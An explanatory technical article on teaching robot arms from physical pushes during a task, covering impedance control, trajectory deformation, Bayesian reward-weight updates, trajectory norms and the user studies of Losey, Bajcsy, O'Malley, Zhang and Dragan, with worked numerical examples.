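# Learning a robot's reward online from physical corrections: trajectory deformation, feature-weight updates and replanning

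## Teaching a robot by pushing it during a task

Learning from physical corrections is a robotics technique in which a person pushes a robot arm during a task, and the arm responds by changing both its motion and its estimate of what the person wants. The standard example comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017). An arm is moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table and holds it too high. The mug would break if it slipped from that height, so the person presses the arm down towards the table.

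A push like this is a physical correction, meaning a force or displacement that a person applies to a robot during its task to change what it does. When the person lets go, an arm with a conventional controller lifts the mug back to its old height, so the person has to push again or keep pushing until the mug arrives. The technique aims to make the arm keep the mug low after one or two pushes, including on parts of the path where nobody touched it.

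### Why the arm goes back

The usual way to make an arm yield to a hand is impedance control, under which the arm behaves like a spring and damper around its planned path. The idea goes back to Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, a three-part paper of 1985, which argued that an arm in contact with other objects needs more than control of its position or of its force: the controller must also govern the dynamic behaviour that links the two. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, used this simple form of the law on their robot:

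u_R = B(q̇_R − q̇) + K(q_R − q)

Here q is the arm's actual configuration, meaning the list of its joint angles, and q_R is the configuration that the plan prescribes for the same moment. A dot marks a rate of change, so q̇ is how fast the joints are turning and q̇_R how fast they should be turning. K is the stiffness, or the strength of the spring. B is the damping, which resists any difference in speed and keeps the arm from bouncing. The result, u_R, is the set of torques that the motors apply. (The 2017 paper prints the last bracket the other way round, as q − q_R. With a positive K that would drive the arm away from its plan, and the later paper has it right.)

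Suppose the controller's vertical stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, and other parts of the controller carry the arm's weight. To hold the mug 10 centimetres below its planned height, a person has to keep pressing down with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. When the person lets go, the controller's opposing 20-newton force starts lifting the mug back up. The push changes q but not q_R, because nothing in the control law connects the person's force to the plan.

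Using a softer spring by halving K halves the effort, but the arm still returns to its plan and also follows it less tightly the rest of the time. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of force-aware robot learning, describes this trade-off as inherent in the choice of stiffness. *ReDex* (2026), on correcting robot hands finger by finger, describes the same problem with a learned controller in place of a fixed plan. A compliant joint is still pulled toward the controller's target, which may oppose the operator's correction. In *FlowCorrect* (2026), where a person shifts the robot's motion with a handheld virtual-reality controller, the shift fades after the person releases the button, and the robot goes back to its uncorrected behaviour until it is trained further.

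The arm can also respond to contact by stopping, going limp so that the person can steer it freely, or moving along with the force. Losey and colleagues point out that none of these responses changes the plan. They argue that a planned path is the best path according to some objective, so a robot that resumes the path is treating the objective as certainly correct and the person as a disturbance. But people mostly push a robot because it is doing something wrong. If the path was wrong, so was the objective that produced it, and the push is evidence about the right one. The method depends on this inference, which holds only for intentional pushes, but the basic method would also learn from an accidental bump.

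### What the robot has to learn

To learn an objective the robot needs a way of writing one down. A trajectory, ξ, is the sequence of robot configurations from start to goal, stored as waypoints equally spaced in time. A feature is a measurable property such as height above the table, distance from the person or tilt of the cup. Adding up each feature over all the waypoints gives the feature totals of the path, Φ(ξ). Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much it counts and in which direction, and θ stands for the list of weights. The reward of a path is then the weighted sum

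R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

and the planned trajectory, ξ_R, is the path with the highest reward under the robot's current weights. The controller reads its q_R from that path, moment by moment.

A small example shows how the weights determine which path scores higher. A path starts and ends 40 centimetres above the table, with five waypoints in between whose heights can change. One candidate stays level at 40 centimetres, and another runs at 20. The first feature is the total height of the waypoints. The ends are the same for both paths, so they are left out, and the totals are 2.0 metres for the level path and 1.0 metre for the low one. The second feature, which discourages needless detours, is the sum of the squared height changes between neighbouring points along the whole path. It is zero for the level path and 0.08 for the low one, which has to drop and climb by 0.2 metres, and its weight is −1.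 If height has a weight of zero, the level path scores higher, 0 against −0.08. If height has a weight of −0.1, the low path scores higher, −0.18 against −0.2. The scores are equal when the weight is −0.08, so someone who deliberately pushes the arm from the upper path to the lower one reveals that the weight of height is below −0.08.

The founding papers set up their first user study in much the same way, with one feature for path length, which they call velocity, and one for whatever the robot was getting wrong. They also subtract a penalty for the person's effort from the reward, so the best outcome requires no help from the person.

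The designer can supply the list of features, but the weights depend on the person. One user minds a tilted cup and another minds an arm near the face, and Losey and colleagues note that the same user may want different things from task to task or even from day to day. If the robot had the weights, it would face an ordinary planning problem, and nobody would need to push it. Because the weights are unknown, Bajcsy and colleagues describe the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the state is hidden and the decision-maker gets only clues about it. Here the hidden part is the weights, θ, and the clues are the forces the person applies.

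Solving such a model exactly takes far too long for an arm in motion. Losey and colleagues cite a toy problem with four state variables that recent solvers did not solve exactly within a second. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, plus the weights. The researchers simplify the problem by having the robot plan as if its best guess of the weights were correct. The robot does not make exploratory movements to see how the person reacts, and it does not assume the person will help again.

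The best guess comes from Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior and a likelihood. The prior gives the probability of each possible setting of the weights before anyone has pushed the robot. In this method, it is highest at the initial guess and decreases with distance from it. The likelihood is the probability that a person would have made the observed correction if a given setting were the true one. Multiplying the two for each setting and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the updated probabilities.

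Suppose height either matters or does not, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that it does (the starting value in one of the simulations by Losey and colleagues). If a downward push is nine times as likely from someone who cares about height as from someone who does not, the first push raises the probability to 0.5 and a second, independent push raises it to 0.9. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single most probable setting, which after the second push is "height matters". With several weights that can take any value, the full set of probabilities is too much to keep updating during a movement. The robot therefore keeps only the MAP estimate and has no record of how certain that estimate is.

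### Where the method came from

Teaching a robot by pushing it during a task combines two older lines of research, one on bending planned paths and one on learning rewards. In *Towards Real-Time Execution of Motion Tasks*, Quinlan and Khatib (1991) proposed treating a path as an elastic band. A planner supplies the initial path. An internal contraction force then removes slack while obstacles repel the band, so the path can change shape when an obstacle moves without another call to the planner. In *Elastic Bands*, they suggested ten updates a second as a reasonable goal. In *Elastic Strips*, Brock and Khatib (2002) extended the idea to robots with many joints, including a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom. The external forces in this work come from obstacles, and a person is treated as another obstacle to avoid.

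Reward learning began with demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes complete examples of a task done well and infers the reward weights under which they would score highly, usually after the demonstrations are finished. Complete examples are hard to give on a robot arm. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, and Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, argued that it is easier to improve slightly on a path the robot proposes than to demonstrate the best one. The 2016 paper explains that a demonstrator must position the whole arm correctly at every moment, not just the hand.

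Jain and colleagues scored paths with the same kind of weighted sum and tested their system on 35 household and 16 grocery-checkout tasks. Users viewed proposed paths in a simulator before deciding what feedback to give. On the two-armed robot Baxter, they could hold the wrist, which made the arm feel weightless, and move a bad waypoint to a better place. Each correction improved the robot's next proposal but did not change a movement already under way.

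In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017), a push displaces the arm and also bends a stretch of its future path, which rejoins the original path after a fixed interval. People who tried this on a haptic device (a motorised handle that pushes back) used less force than with impedance control alone. However, the device didn't learn why they were pushing, which limits how much of the task a correction can affect. Losey and colleagues give the example of a robot that passes two tables. If someone pushes it closer to the first, a robot that has learned a reward will also move closer to the second.

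Bajcsy and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2017. They treated the bent path as evidence about the reward and acted on it before the task was over. In a study with ten participants, this reduced both the force people applied and the time they spent correcting the arm. Losey and colleagues extended the work with a fuller derivation, simulations, and a variant that changes only one weight per push, since a person pressing a cup down can easily tilt it as well.

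Much of the 2025 and 2026 research on human interventions skips the reward and directly trains the policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) does this with pushes on a compliant arm. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 91 per cent success after a few rounds of offline training, without a reward model. Learning what people value from their corrections remains an active if smaller field. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) worked with 876 corrections from 120 people. The older weight update still has the advantage of taking effect during the movement that the person is correcting.

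### The loop in four steps

While a person is pushing, the robot goes through four steps again and again, and the impedance controller runs underneath them the whole time.

1. Deform. This step takes in the planned trajectory ξ_R and the measured push. Since a push acts at one moment only, the step spreads it to the neighbouring waypoints while start and goal stay where they are. It gives out the deformed trajectory ξ_H, an estimate of the path the person intended.
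2. Interpret. This step takes in both trajectories and treats ξ_H as a choice that the person made over other possible corrections. It gives out the likelihood: for each setting of the weights, how probable that choice would have been.
3. Update. This step takes in the likelihood and the current weights, and gives out a new MAP estimate. After some approximation the calculation shrinks to a subtraction of feature totals, Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), and a shift of the weights in that direction. The running program therefore never computes the second step separately; the second step is there to justify the third.
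4. Replan. This step takes in the new weights and gives out a new planned trajectory, the best one under those weights, which the controller starts to track.

The fourth step lets the person's push change q_R, which impedance control did not allow. The push acts indirectly, by changing the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot that plans a straight line past two obstacles. The person pushes it away from the first. After the update, the new plan keeps a greater distance from both obstacles, even though the robot has not yet reached the second.

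A robot that misinterprets a push will carry the mistake into the rest of its plan. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person who drags an arm away from a laptop. The same drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these four effects could explain the push.

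## Turning one push into a change of the whole path

The first step of the loop turns a push at one moment into a complete path, the deformed trajectory ξ_H. Someone who presses a mug towards the table wants it lower for a while, so other waypoints have to move along with the one under the person's hand. If only that waypoint moved, the path would drop there and jump back up at the next. The robot therefore needs a rule for how far to move the others.

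Losey and O'Malley derived a rule of this kind for their haptic device, which follows the bent path directly. The papers on reward learning use a shorter formula based on it. The longer derivation comes first because it shows which assumptions the shorter formula keeps and drops.

### Balancing the push against jerk

The derivation deals with one coordinate at a time, for example the height of the robot's hand. It takes the stretch of the planned path that begins now and lasts τ seconds. With a waypoint every δ seconds, the stretch has N = τ/δ + 1 waypoints. V is the list of changes to those waypoints, so the bent stretch is the old stretch plus V. Losey and O'Malley choose the V with the lowest energy:

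E(V) = E₀ − V·F + (1/2c) VᵀAV

E₀ is the energy of the old stretch, which V does not affect. F lists the force that the person applies at each waypoint, so V·F is the work done by the push along the change. Moving the path in the direction of the push lowers the energy. The last term raises it again when the change is jerky, jerk being the rate at which acceleration changes. The constant c sets how much jerk a given amount of work can buy. (The paper calls it α, a letter that stands for the step size in the weight update here.)

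Jerk can be approximated from waypoints by taking the third difference of four neighbouring changes, V_{j+3} − 3V_{j+2} + 3V_{j+1} − V_j, and dividing it by δ³. A matrix D computes all the third differences at once, counting the change as zero beyond both ends of the stretch. Then A = DᵀD, and VᵀAV is the sum of the squared third differences. The rest of the method uses A as the trajectory norm, which measures the distance between two paths. The paper's notation is different, with A for D and R for DᵀD.

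The penalty applies to the jerk of the change to the path, not of the path itself, so a sharp corner in the planned path is kept. Losey and O'Malley chose jerk because minimum-jerk curves describe human reaching movements well, and they wanted the robot's response to feel natural to the person holding it.

F has N entries, but the robot has measured only the first because the others lie in the future. Losey and O'Malley fill in the rest by assuming that the person will keep applying the present force f, so every entry equals f. They base this assumption on *Less Is More*, in which Chipalkatty, Droge and Egerstedt compared several ways of predicting human input for a robot that plans ahead. The simpler predictions worked better than the complex ones, and users preferred them.

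A constant forecast is least accurate when the force changes quickly. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that uses such a forecast, though to cancel the push rather than follow it. The robot typically deviated by 0.33 millimetres under a 15-newton force that switched on and stayed constant, and by 0.87 millimetres under one that rose and fell once a second. Both deviations are far smaller than the 30 to 40 millimetres under ordinary impedance control, but the difference between them shows that the constant model lags behind a changing force.

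The bent stretch must also join the rest of the path smoothly. With the impedance controller's spring still at 200 newtons per metre, a sudden 3-centimetre shift in the plan would change the force on the person's hand by 6 newtons at once. A sudden change in planned speed would have a similar effect through the damper. To keep the force continuous, Losey and O'Malley require both V and its rate of change to be zero at the start and end of the stretch. This means the first two and last two waypoints must stay where they are, which is written BV = 0, where B is a four-row matrix that picks out those four waypoints.

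Because of these constraints, the robot must predict future force. If it assumed that the push would end immediately, the only force in F would act on the first waypoint, which cannot move, and the path would not bend.

### Solving for the shape

Finding the lowest energy under fixed constraints is a standard use of Lagrange multipliers. The method adds λᵀBV to the energy, where λ holds four unknown numbers, one for each fixed waypoint. They act like the forces needed to hold those waypoints in place. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to V and λ are both zero:

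−F + (1/c)AV + Bᵀλ = 0  and  BV = 0

The first equation gives V = cA⁻¹(F − Bᵀλ). Substituting this into the second gives λ = (BA⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹BA⁻¹F. Putting λ back, and writing F as the force f times a column of ones, **1**, leaves

V = c f G,  where  G = [I − A⁻¹Bᵀ(BA⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹B] A⁻¹**1**

I is the identity matrix. The second derivative of the energy is A/c, which is positive definite, so the solution is a minimum. G depends only on the number of waypoints, so the robot can compute it once before it starts moving. After that, each push only scales a fixed shape.

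For this particular A the shape has a simple closed form. Waypoint j moves in proportion to

j(j−1)(j−2)(N−1−j)(N−j)(N+1−j)

A stretch of seven waypoints therefore moves in the proportions 0, 0, 5, 8, 5, 0, 0. As the number of waypoints grows, the curve approaches x³(1−x)³, a smooth bump that peaks in the middle, where x runs from 0 at the start of the stretch to 1 at its end. The plan changes most τ/2 seconds ahead of the arm. It does not change at the arm's present position, where only the impedance controller lets the arm give way to the hand.

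### How far and how fast the path bends

The constant c still needs a value. A robot that updates its path every millisecond bends it ten times as often as one that updates every 10 milliseconds, so each of its changes should be a tenth as large. The size of G also varies with the number of waypoints. Losey and O'Malley correct for both by writing the change as

V = μ δ H f,  with  H = (√N / ‖G‖) G

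The rescaling gives H a root-mean-square value of 1 regardless of the number of waypoints, and its peak is about 1.7. In the baseline simulation, μ is 1 metre per newton-second and δ is 10 milliseconds, so a force of 1 newton moves the peak by about 1.7 centimetres at each update. If δ were 1 millisecond, each update would move the peak by about 1.7 millimetres, and updates would happen ten times as often. Simulations with 11 and 1,001 waypoints traced the same underlying path, though the one with 11 followed it less closely. Even with 5,001 waypoints, the simulation ran ten times faster than real time on a laptop.

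The designer still has to choose μ and τ. μ sets how much a given force bends the path. A high value gives the person more control, and a value near zero makes the path almost impossible to bend. τ sets how far ahead a push affects the path and how long the robot takes to return to its original path after the person lets go. A longer τ also increases the total bend, because more updates contribute to each waypoint. Losey and O'Malley therefore advise reducing μ when increasing τ, and starting with both close to zero.

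For a robot that moves in several directions, the calculation runs separately on each coordinate with the same H. A push can make the arm move faster or slower along part of the path, but it never changes the total duration of the task.

The robot applies a new change at every update, so a steady push keeps bending the path further. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) avoids this build-up with a planner that averages the force over a short window, converts it into a displacement with an upper limit, and adds only the difference from the previous window. A steady push therefore bends the path only once. The planner uses a fixed bump, 16x²(1−x)², instead of an optimisation. This bump satisfies the same conditions on position and speed at both ends but is slightly wider than the minimum-jerk shape. A quarter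 of the way along, it has reached 56 per cent of its peak instead of 42. The length of the bent stretch is proportional to the force, so harder pushes affect the path further ahead.

Song and colleagues tested this on a seven-joint arm in a computer-disassembly task where the robot's camera had missed a computer case in the way. One sideways push sent the arm around an upright case, and one upward push sent it over a case lying flat. In a third trial, the operator pushed earlier, but the new path still came too close to the case, so the operator pushed twice more. The last of these pushes was deliberately strong and sent the arm much further out than necessary, so the operator pushed it down again to bring it back sooner. The designers still tune the planner's sensitivity to force by hand and suggest learning it for each user.

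### The shorter formula used for learning

For reward learning, Bajcsy and colleagues and later Losey and colleagues replaced all this with one line:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

U has an entry for every waypoint. The entry for the current moment is the push, u, and the others are zero. A now covers the whole path from start to goal, both of which stay fixed. As before, the formula comes from minimising an energy of the same kind, here ½VᵀAV − μV·U. Setting its gradient, AV − μU, to zero gives V = μA⁻¹U. This formula no longer includes the factor δ, so if u is a force, μ is now in metres per newton, and values of μ from the earlier formula can't be reused here.

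The shorter formula also needs no forecast. It uses the force at a single moment, which works because the pushed waypoint is now free to move. The constraints on speed are unnecessary as well. A robot that tracks its deformed path must not jolt the person's hand, but a robot that learns a reward never follows ξ_H, so a sharp corner in that path does no harm.

CHOMP, a widely used path optimiser, also multiplies by A⁻¹. It computes the direction each waypoint should move to lower a cost, then uses A⁻¹ to spread that change smoothly along the path. Losey and O'Malley had already noticed that a person's force can replace the computed direction. The robot can take such a step without knowing the person's objective, because the force indicates which direction lowers the person's cost.

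For the earlier example of a level path with five movable waypoints, A can be the five-by-five matrix with 2 on the diagonal, −1 directly beside it and 0 elsewhere. VᵀAV is then the sum of the squared differences between the changes at neighbouring waypoints, with the changes at the fixed ends counted as zero. This is a velocity norm, the type Losey and colleagues report using on their robot. The 2017 paper reports a norm based on acceleration instead.

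The inverse is symmetric, with entries A⁻¹[i,j] = i(6−j)/6 for i ≤ j. Its middle column is 1/2, 1, 3/2, 1, 1/2. If someone pushes down at the middle waypoint with μu = −0.2 metres, the waypoints change by −0.2 times that column.

| Waypoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned height (cm) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Change after a push at waypoint 3 (cm) | −10 | −20 | −30 | −20 | −10 |
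| Deformed height (cm) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Change after the same push at waypoint 1 (cm) | −16.7 | −13.3 | −10 | −6.7 | −3.3 |

The result satisfies AV = μU. At the middle waypoint, the entry of AV is 2 × (−0.3) + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.2. Everywhere else, each change is the average of its two neighbours, so that entry is zero. The bent path has the shape of a taut string pulled down at one point, with straight sides and a corner where the finger is.

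A push near a fixed end of the path moves it less, just as a taut string gives less when pulled near a fixed end. The relevant entry for the middle waypoint, A⁻¹[3,3], is 3/2, while the entry for the first waypoint, A⁻¹[1,1], is only 5/6. The force that moves the middle waypoint by 30 centimetres therefore moves the first by only 16.7 when applied there, and the changes at all five waypoints add up to 50 centimetres instead of 90. To lower the first waypoint by 30 centimetres, the person would have to push 1.8 times as hard.

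This is a problem for learning because a person who pushes early in the task may care about height just as much as one who pushes halfway through, but the early push produces a smaller difference between ξ_H and ξ_R. ξ_H can also differ from where the arm actually went. Losey and colleagues describe ξ_H as the path closest to the old one that passes through the corrected point's new position, but the formula produces that path only if μ suits the waypoint. In the earlier impedance-control example, a 20-newton push lowers the arm by 10 centimetres at any waypoint if the spring is the same everywhere. With μ set to 1/300 metres per newton, a push at the middle waypoint lowers ξ_H there by the same 10 centimetres. An identical push at the first waypoint lowers ξ_H there by only 5.6 centimetres, although the arm again sinks by 10.

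One remedy is to start from the measured displacement, d, instead of the force. The changes are then d times column t of A⁻¹, divided by A⁻¹[t,t], where t is the number of the pushed waypoint. This scales the deformation without changing its shape, so that the pushed waypoint of ξ_H lands exactly where the hand put it.

### Changing waypoints the arm has passed

When the person pushes at the middle waypoint, the arm has already passed the first two. The shorter formula still moves those two, by 10 and 20 centimetres, which is a third of the total change along the path. Losey and O'Malley's original formula changes only the part of the path still ahead. On this coarse path it could not change anything, because only four points remain from the middle waypoint to the goal and the constraints would fix all four.

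When applied to a path from start to goal, Bajcsy and colleagues' formula changes waypoints on both sides of the push, although they describe the push as spreading along the rest of the path, which suggests a change to the future only. Changing the earlier waypoints would be pointless if the robot had to follow the bent path. It makes more sense when the bent path is used as evidence about the reward, because someone who wants the mug lower now would probably have wanted it lower a moment ago. This is still an assumption about a part of the movement that the person did not correct.

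### The wrist-robot experiment

Losey and O'Malley tested their original formula, which bends a future stretch of the path, on the OpenWrist, an exoskeleton for wrist rehabilitation. Ten people each held its handle and watched a cursor on a screen. The robot turned the person's wrist to move the cursor around a circle once every 6.3 seconds, and the circle passed through two virtual obstacles. The participants had to steer around the obstacles and otherwise keep to the circle.

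Participants did the task with impedance control alone and with path deformation added, in varied order. They did 50 practice rounds with each controller, then 15 more, of which the last ten counted. The spring and damper were the same in both conditions. With deformation on, the robot updated its path a thousand times a second, and each push changed the next 1.25 seconds of it. A filter and a minimum-force threshold kept slight or accidental contact from bending the path.

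| Average per round | Impedance control alone | With path deformation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied torque (Nm) | 4.64 | 2.25 | < 0.001 |
| Time spent pushing | 57.9% | 20.8% | < 0.001 |
| Smoothness (closer to zero is smoother) | −2.91 | −2.66 | 0.027 |
| Time in contact with obstacles | 0.71% | 1.41% | 0.260 |
| Tracking error away from obstacles (rad) | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.073 |

With deformation, participants needed about half as much torque as with impedance control and pushed for about a third of the time. The paper defines its torque figures as totals over a round, although it gives them in a unit that fits an average over time. The totals correspond to means of about 0.74 newton-metres with impedance control and 0.36 with deformation.

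The evidence that accuracy did not suffer is weaker. Neither collisions nor tracking error changed by a statistically significant amount, but average time in contact with obstacles doubled and average tracking error rose by about two thirds. Ten participants are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy. Some increase in tracking error would be expected, because the bent path takes 1.25 seconds, a fifth of a round, to rejoin the circle after the person lets go.

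It is also unclear how much of the reduction in torque came from deforming the path and how much from making the robot easier to move, because the study did not test impedance control with a softer spring, which would also have lowered the torque. Losey and O'Malley recommend a stiffer spring when using deformation, since some participants said informally that they would prefer one.

The benefit seems to depend on the task. The obstacles on the circle called for short detours, after which the original path was right again. Local deformation is little help to someone who wants a lasting change, because the path soon returns to its old course. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, a later study on the same type of robot, Losey and O'Malley (2019) gave 12 people tasks that included moving to a quite different path and changing the timing. Local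 deformation scored 1.4 on a seven-point scale where 7 meant that corrections took little effort, while a robot that simply gave way during contact scored 4.9. Participants also found deformation slow to respond, rating it 2.9.

### Paths the arm cannot follow

Neither formula contains a term for obstacles or joint limits, so a push can produce a path that goes through the table or bends a joint too far. Losey and O'Malley suggest two solutions. The designer can add obstacles and joint limits to the optimisation as costs or constraints, as other path planners do. Or the robot can check each new path against a safety margin and keep the last acceptable path if the new one fails. They consider the second option more straightforward, though checking for collisions takes time and may lower the update rate.

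Rejection works well when updates are small. At 1.7 millimetres per update, a path pushed towards a table moves down gradually and stops when the next step would break the margin, so the person gets most of what they asked for. If a formula turns the push into one large change, rejecting that change loses the whole correction.

Even when the plan is acceptable, the person can push the arm away from it and into something, so the controller has to prevent collisions. In simulation, *Adaptive Admittance Control for Safety-Critical Physical Human Robot Collaboration* (2022) let a robot's path yield to a person's force while keeping it inside a rectangular workspace and away from obstacles. The controller had to enforce both limits together, because when it enforced only the distance to the obstacle, the robot avoided the obstacle by moving dangerously close to the edge of the workspace. *Viability-Preserving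 Passive Torque Control* (2025) reports a test of a similar safeguard on a real seven-joint arm. When someone pushed the arm towards a nearby sphere, the arm resisted and stopped before touching it. That controller needs to know the obstacle's position, which a motion-capture system supplied in the experiment.

In reward learning, an impossible ξ_H does not endanger anyone, since the arm never follows it, and the algorithm of Losey and colleagues has no step for rejecting it. But it can distort the evidence. In the earlier example, the lower path has five waypoints, all 20 centimetres above the table. The same push at the middle, with μu = −0.2 metres, would put the middle waypoint 10 centimetres below the tabletop, and the robot would add this impossible height to its feature totals. Discarding ξ_H would be worse, because the person has made it clear that the mug should be lower. Shrinking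 the whole change by a third would leave the middle waypoint just touching the table, and shrinking it slightly more would leave a safety margin while preserving the direction of the correction.

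## How far along the path a push should spread

Choosing the trajectory norm A means guessing how much of the path the person meant to change. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) compared several such guesses in simulation and two of them with people.

They treat the problem as function approximation. A trajectory is a function from time to configuration, the planned trajectory is the robot's current estimate of the function the person wants, and a correction supplies one new data point. The robot should fit that point and otherwise change its estimate as little as possible:

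minimise ½VᵀAV, subject to V_t = d, with no change at the start or the goal

V is again the list of changes to the path, and d is the displacement of the corrected waypoint t. A Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition V_t = d gives AV = λe_t, where e_t is 1 at waypoint t and 0 elsewhere. V must therefore be a multiple of column t of A⁻¹, and because V_t has to equal d,

V_i = d · A⁻¹[i,t] / A⁻¹[t,t]

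This is the rescaled column used earlier to remedy weak early pushes. It holds when A covers only the movable waypoints. Zhang and Dragan include the two endpoints in A and give each its own multiplier, which leads to the same answer for the velocity norm.

### Three norms on the five-waypoint path

The simplest choice for A is the identity matrix. Distance is then Euclidean and nothing links a waypoint to its neighbours, so only the corrected waypoint moves. Jain and colleagues had made this choice implicitly when they let users drag a single waypoint to a better place. Zhang and Dragan think it is reasonable for planners that produce a few waypoints far apart. On a smooth path with many waypoints, it amounts to assuming that the person wanted the arm to jerk out to one point and straight back.

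The velocity norm gives the straight-sided tent from the earlier example. Using it means assuming that the person wants to correct the entire path, by an amount that decreases evenly with distance from the push.

The third option sets A⁻¹ directly, as a Gaussian kernel:

A⁻¹[i,j] ∝ exp(−(i−j)²/2σ²)

The width σ, measured in waypoints, sets how much of the path the correction affects. The designer chooses it, and a very small σ gives nearly the same result as the identity. Here the ends do need their own multipliers, because a Gaussian bump never quite reaches zero.

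Suppose someone lowers the middle waypoint of the level path by 30 centimetres. The last column uses the reward from the earlier example, with a weight of −0.1 on total height and −1 on the sum of squared height changes.

| Norm | Changes at waypoints 1 to 5 (cm) | Change in total height (m) | Reward compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0, 0, −30, 0, 0 | −0.30 | −0.150 |
| Velocity | −10, −20, −30, −20, −10 | −0.90 | +0.030 |
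| Gaussian, σ = 1 | −3.9, −18.2, −30, −18.2, −3.9 | −0.74 | +0.002 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | −11.7, −24.4, −30, −24.4, −11.7 | −1.02 | +0.036 |

The identity produces a path that is worse than the plan for the person who made the correction, because the detour loses more reward than the lower height gains. Zhang and Dragan had warned of this for any task in which smoothness is part of what the person wants. The single-waypoint path beats the plan only if the weight of height is below −0.6, while the tent beats it at any weight below about −0.067.

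### Fixing the displacement or fixing the force

The formula in the founding papers, ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U, holds the force fixed instead, so A controls both the size and the shape of the deformation. The push that lowers the middle waypoint by 30 centimetres under the velocity norm lowers it by only 20 under the identity. Doubling every entry of A halves the deformation. In Zhang and Dragan's version the doubling cancels out, so changing the norm changes only the deformation's shape.

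*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines the corrected path by its displacement, Δq, but its summary table gives the path as ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, omitting the division by A⁻¹[t,t]. Under the velocity norm, this omission would turn a 30-centimetre displacement at the middle waypoint into 45 centimetres and put the mug 5 centimetres below the tabletop.

Which version suits a robot depends on how people correct it. Zhang and Dragan's users watched a complete path first, then picked a waypoint and moved the arm there while its motors only supported its weight, so the users alone chose the displacement. When someone corrects the arm during a task, the controller's spring resists the hand. At the earlier stiffness, lowering the mug by 30 centimetres takes 60 newtons, and many people will settle for a smaller correction than they want. *Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2017)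 handles this case by multiplying the sensed force by a gain, adding the result to the arm's present position, and making the path pass through that point a moment later. The designer has to choose the gain, which does the same job as μ.

### Clutter

For their simulations, Zhang and Dragan generated environments containing objects of several types and gave each environment a random set of true weights. A path could score well by staying away from some types and close to others. They varied the number of types and the number of objects per type, with 25 environments for each combination. The simulated user found the moment when the planned path was furthest from the best path and moved that waypoint exactly onto the best path. The robot started with all weights at zero and replanned after each correction. Zhang and Dragan measured how far each plan fell short of the best reward, on a scale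 where the best path scores 0 and the initial straight line scores 1.

They also tuned the step size α separately for each norm. A wide spread changes the feature totals more (three times as much for the tent as for the identity in the table above), so it works best with a smaller step. Without the tuning, a norm could have done well or badly just because of the size of its updates. However, the tuning requires the true weights, which are unknown when a robot starts working with a new user.

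In simple environments, with few types and few objects, wider spreading left a smaller shortfall. As the environments became more crowded, narrower spreading worked better. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the identity overall, except in environments with both many objects and many types.

A likely reason is that when only one object makes the best path differ from the planned one, the difference is a single broad bump, which a wide kernel fits well. Several objects can pull the path in different directions within a short distance, and a wide kernel then shifts the path the wrong way on one or both sides of the corrected waypoint.

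Suppose a laptop stands under waypoint 2 of the five-waypoint path, and the person wants the mug to stay at least 25 centimetres above it. The person lowers the mug at the middle waypoint, which is already past the laptop. The tent also lowers waypoint 2, to 20 centimetres, and the robot treats this as evidence that the person doesn't mind having a mug close to the laptop. The wider Gaussian lowers waypoint 2 to 15.6 centimetres, which makes the false evidence stronger. With the identity, waypoint 2 stays at 40 centimetres, so the robot learns nothing about the laptop. The person can fix the mistake with a later correction, but only if they notice it.

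### The study with 26 people

Zhang and Dragan then recruited 26 students to correct a seven-joint JACO2 arm carrying a cup. The cup had to stay above the table, close to it, and away from a laptop. Each participant used both the identity and the velocity norm, in counterbalanced order, and could give up to five corrections with each. The researchers assigned each person to one of two environments, designed so that one might favour wide spreading and the other local corrections. They told some participants to correct the point where the planned path differed most from the target, and let the rest correct any point.

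The table shows how the norm affected each measure. F compares the variation due to the norm with the variation left unexplained, so larger values mean a clearer effect. All the significant differences favoured the velocity norm.

| Measure | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in reward of the planned paths | 48.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Corrected path matched what the user had in mind | 37.1 | < 0.0001 |
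| Planned path matched what the user had in mind | 11.2 | 0.003 |
| Easy to anticipate the robot's response | 25.2 | < 0.0001 |
| Knew what to do to get the task right | 16.0 | 0.0006 |
| Had to keep correcting the robot | 11.3 | 0.003 |
| Robot understood the task by the end | 6.7 | 0.017 |
| Robot improved over time | 3.1 | 0.091 |
| Easy to physically interact with the robot | 0.08 | 0.776 |

It is reassuring that the rating in the last row didn't change with the others, because the norm doesn't affect how the arm feels in the hand. If participants had simply liked one condition better, this rating would probably have changed too.

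The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Its test is F(1,277), and 26 people can give that many degrees of freedom only if each person's successive plans are counted as separate observations. The plans are not independent, because each one builds on the one before. The ratings are tested as F(1,22), which is in proportion to the number of people. The rating of the corrected path is the study's best evidence that a spread-out change is closer to what people intend.

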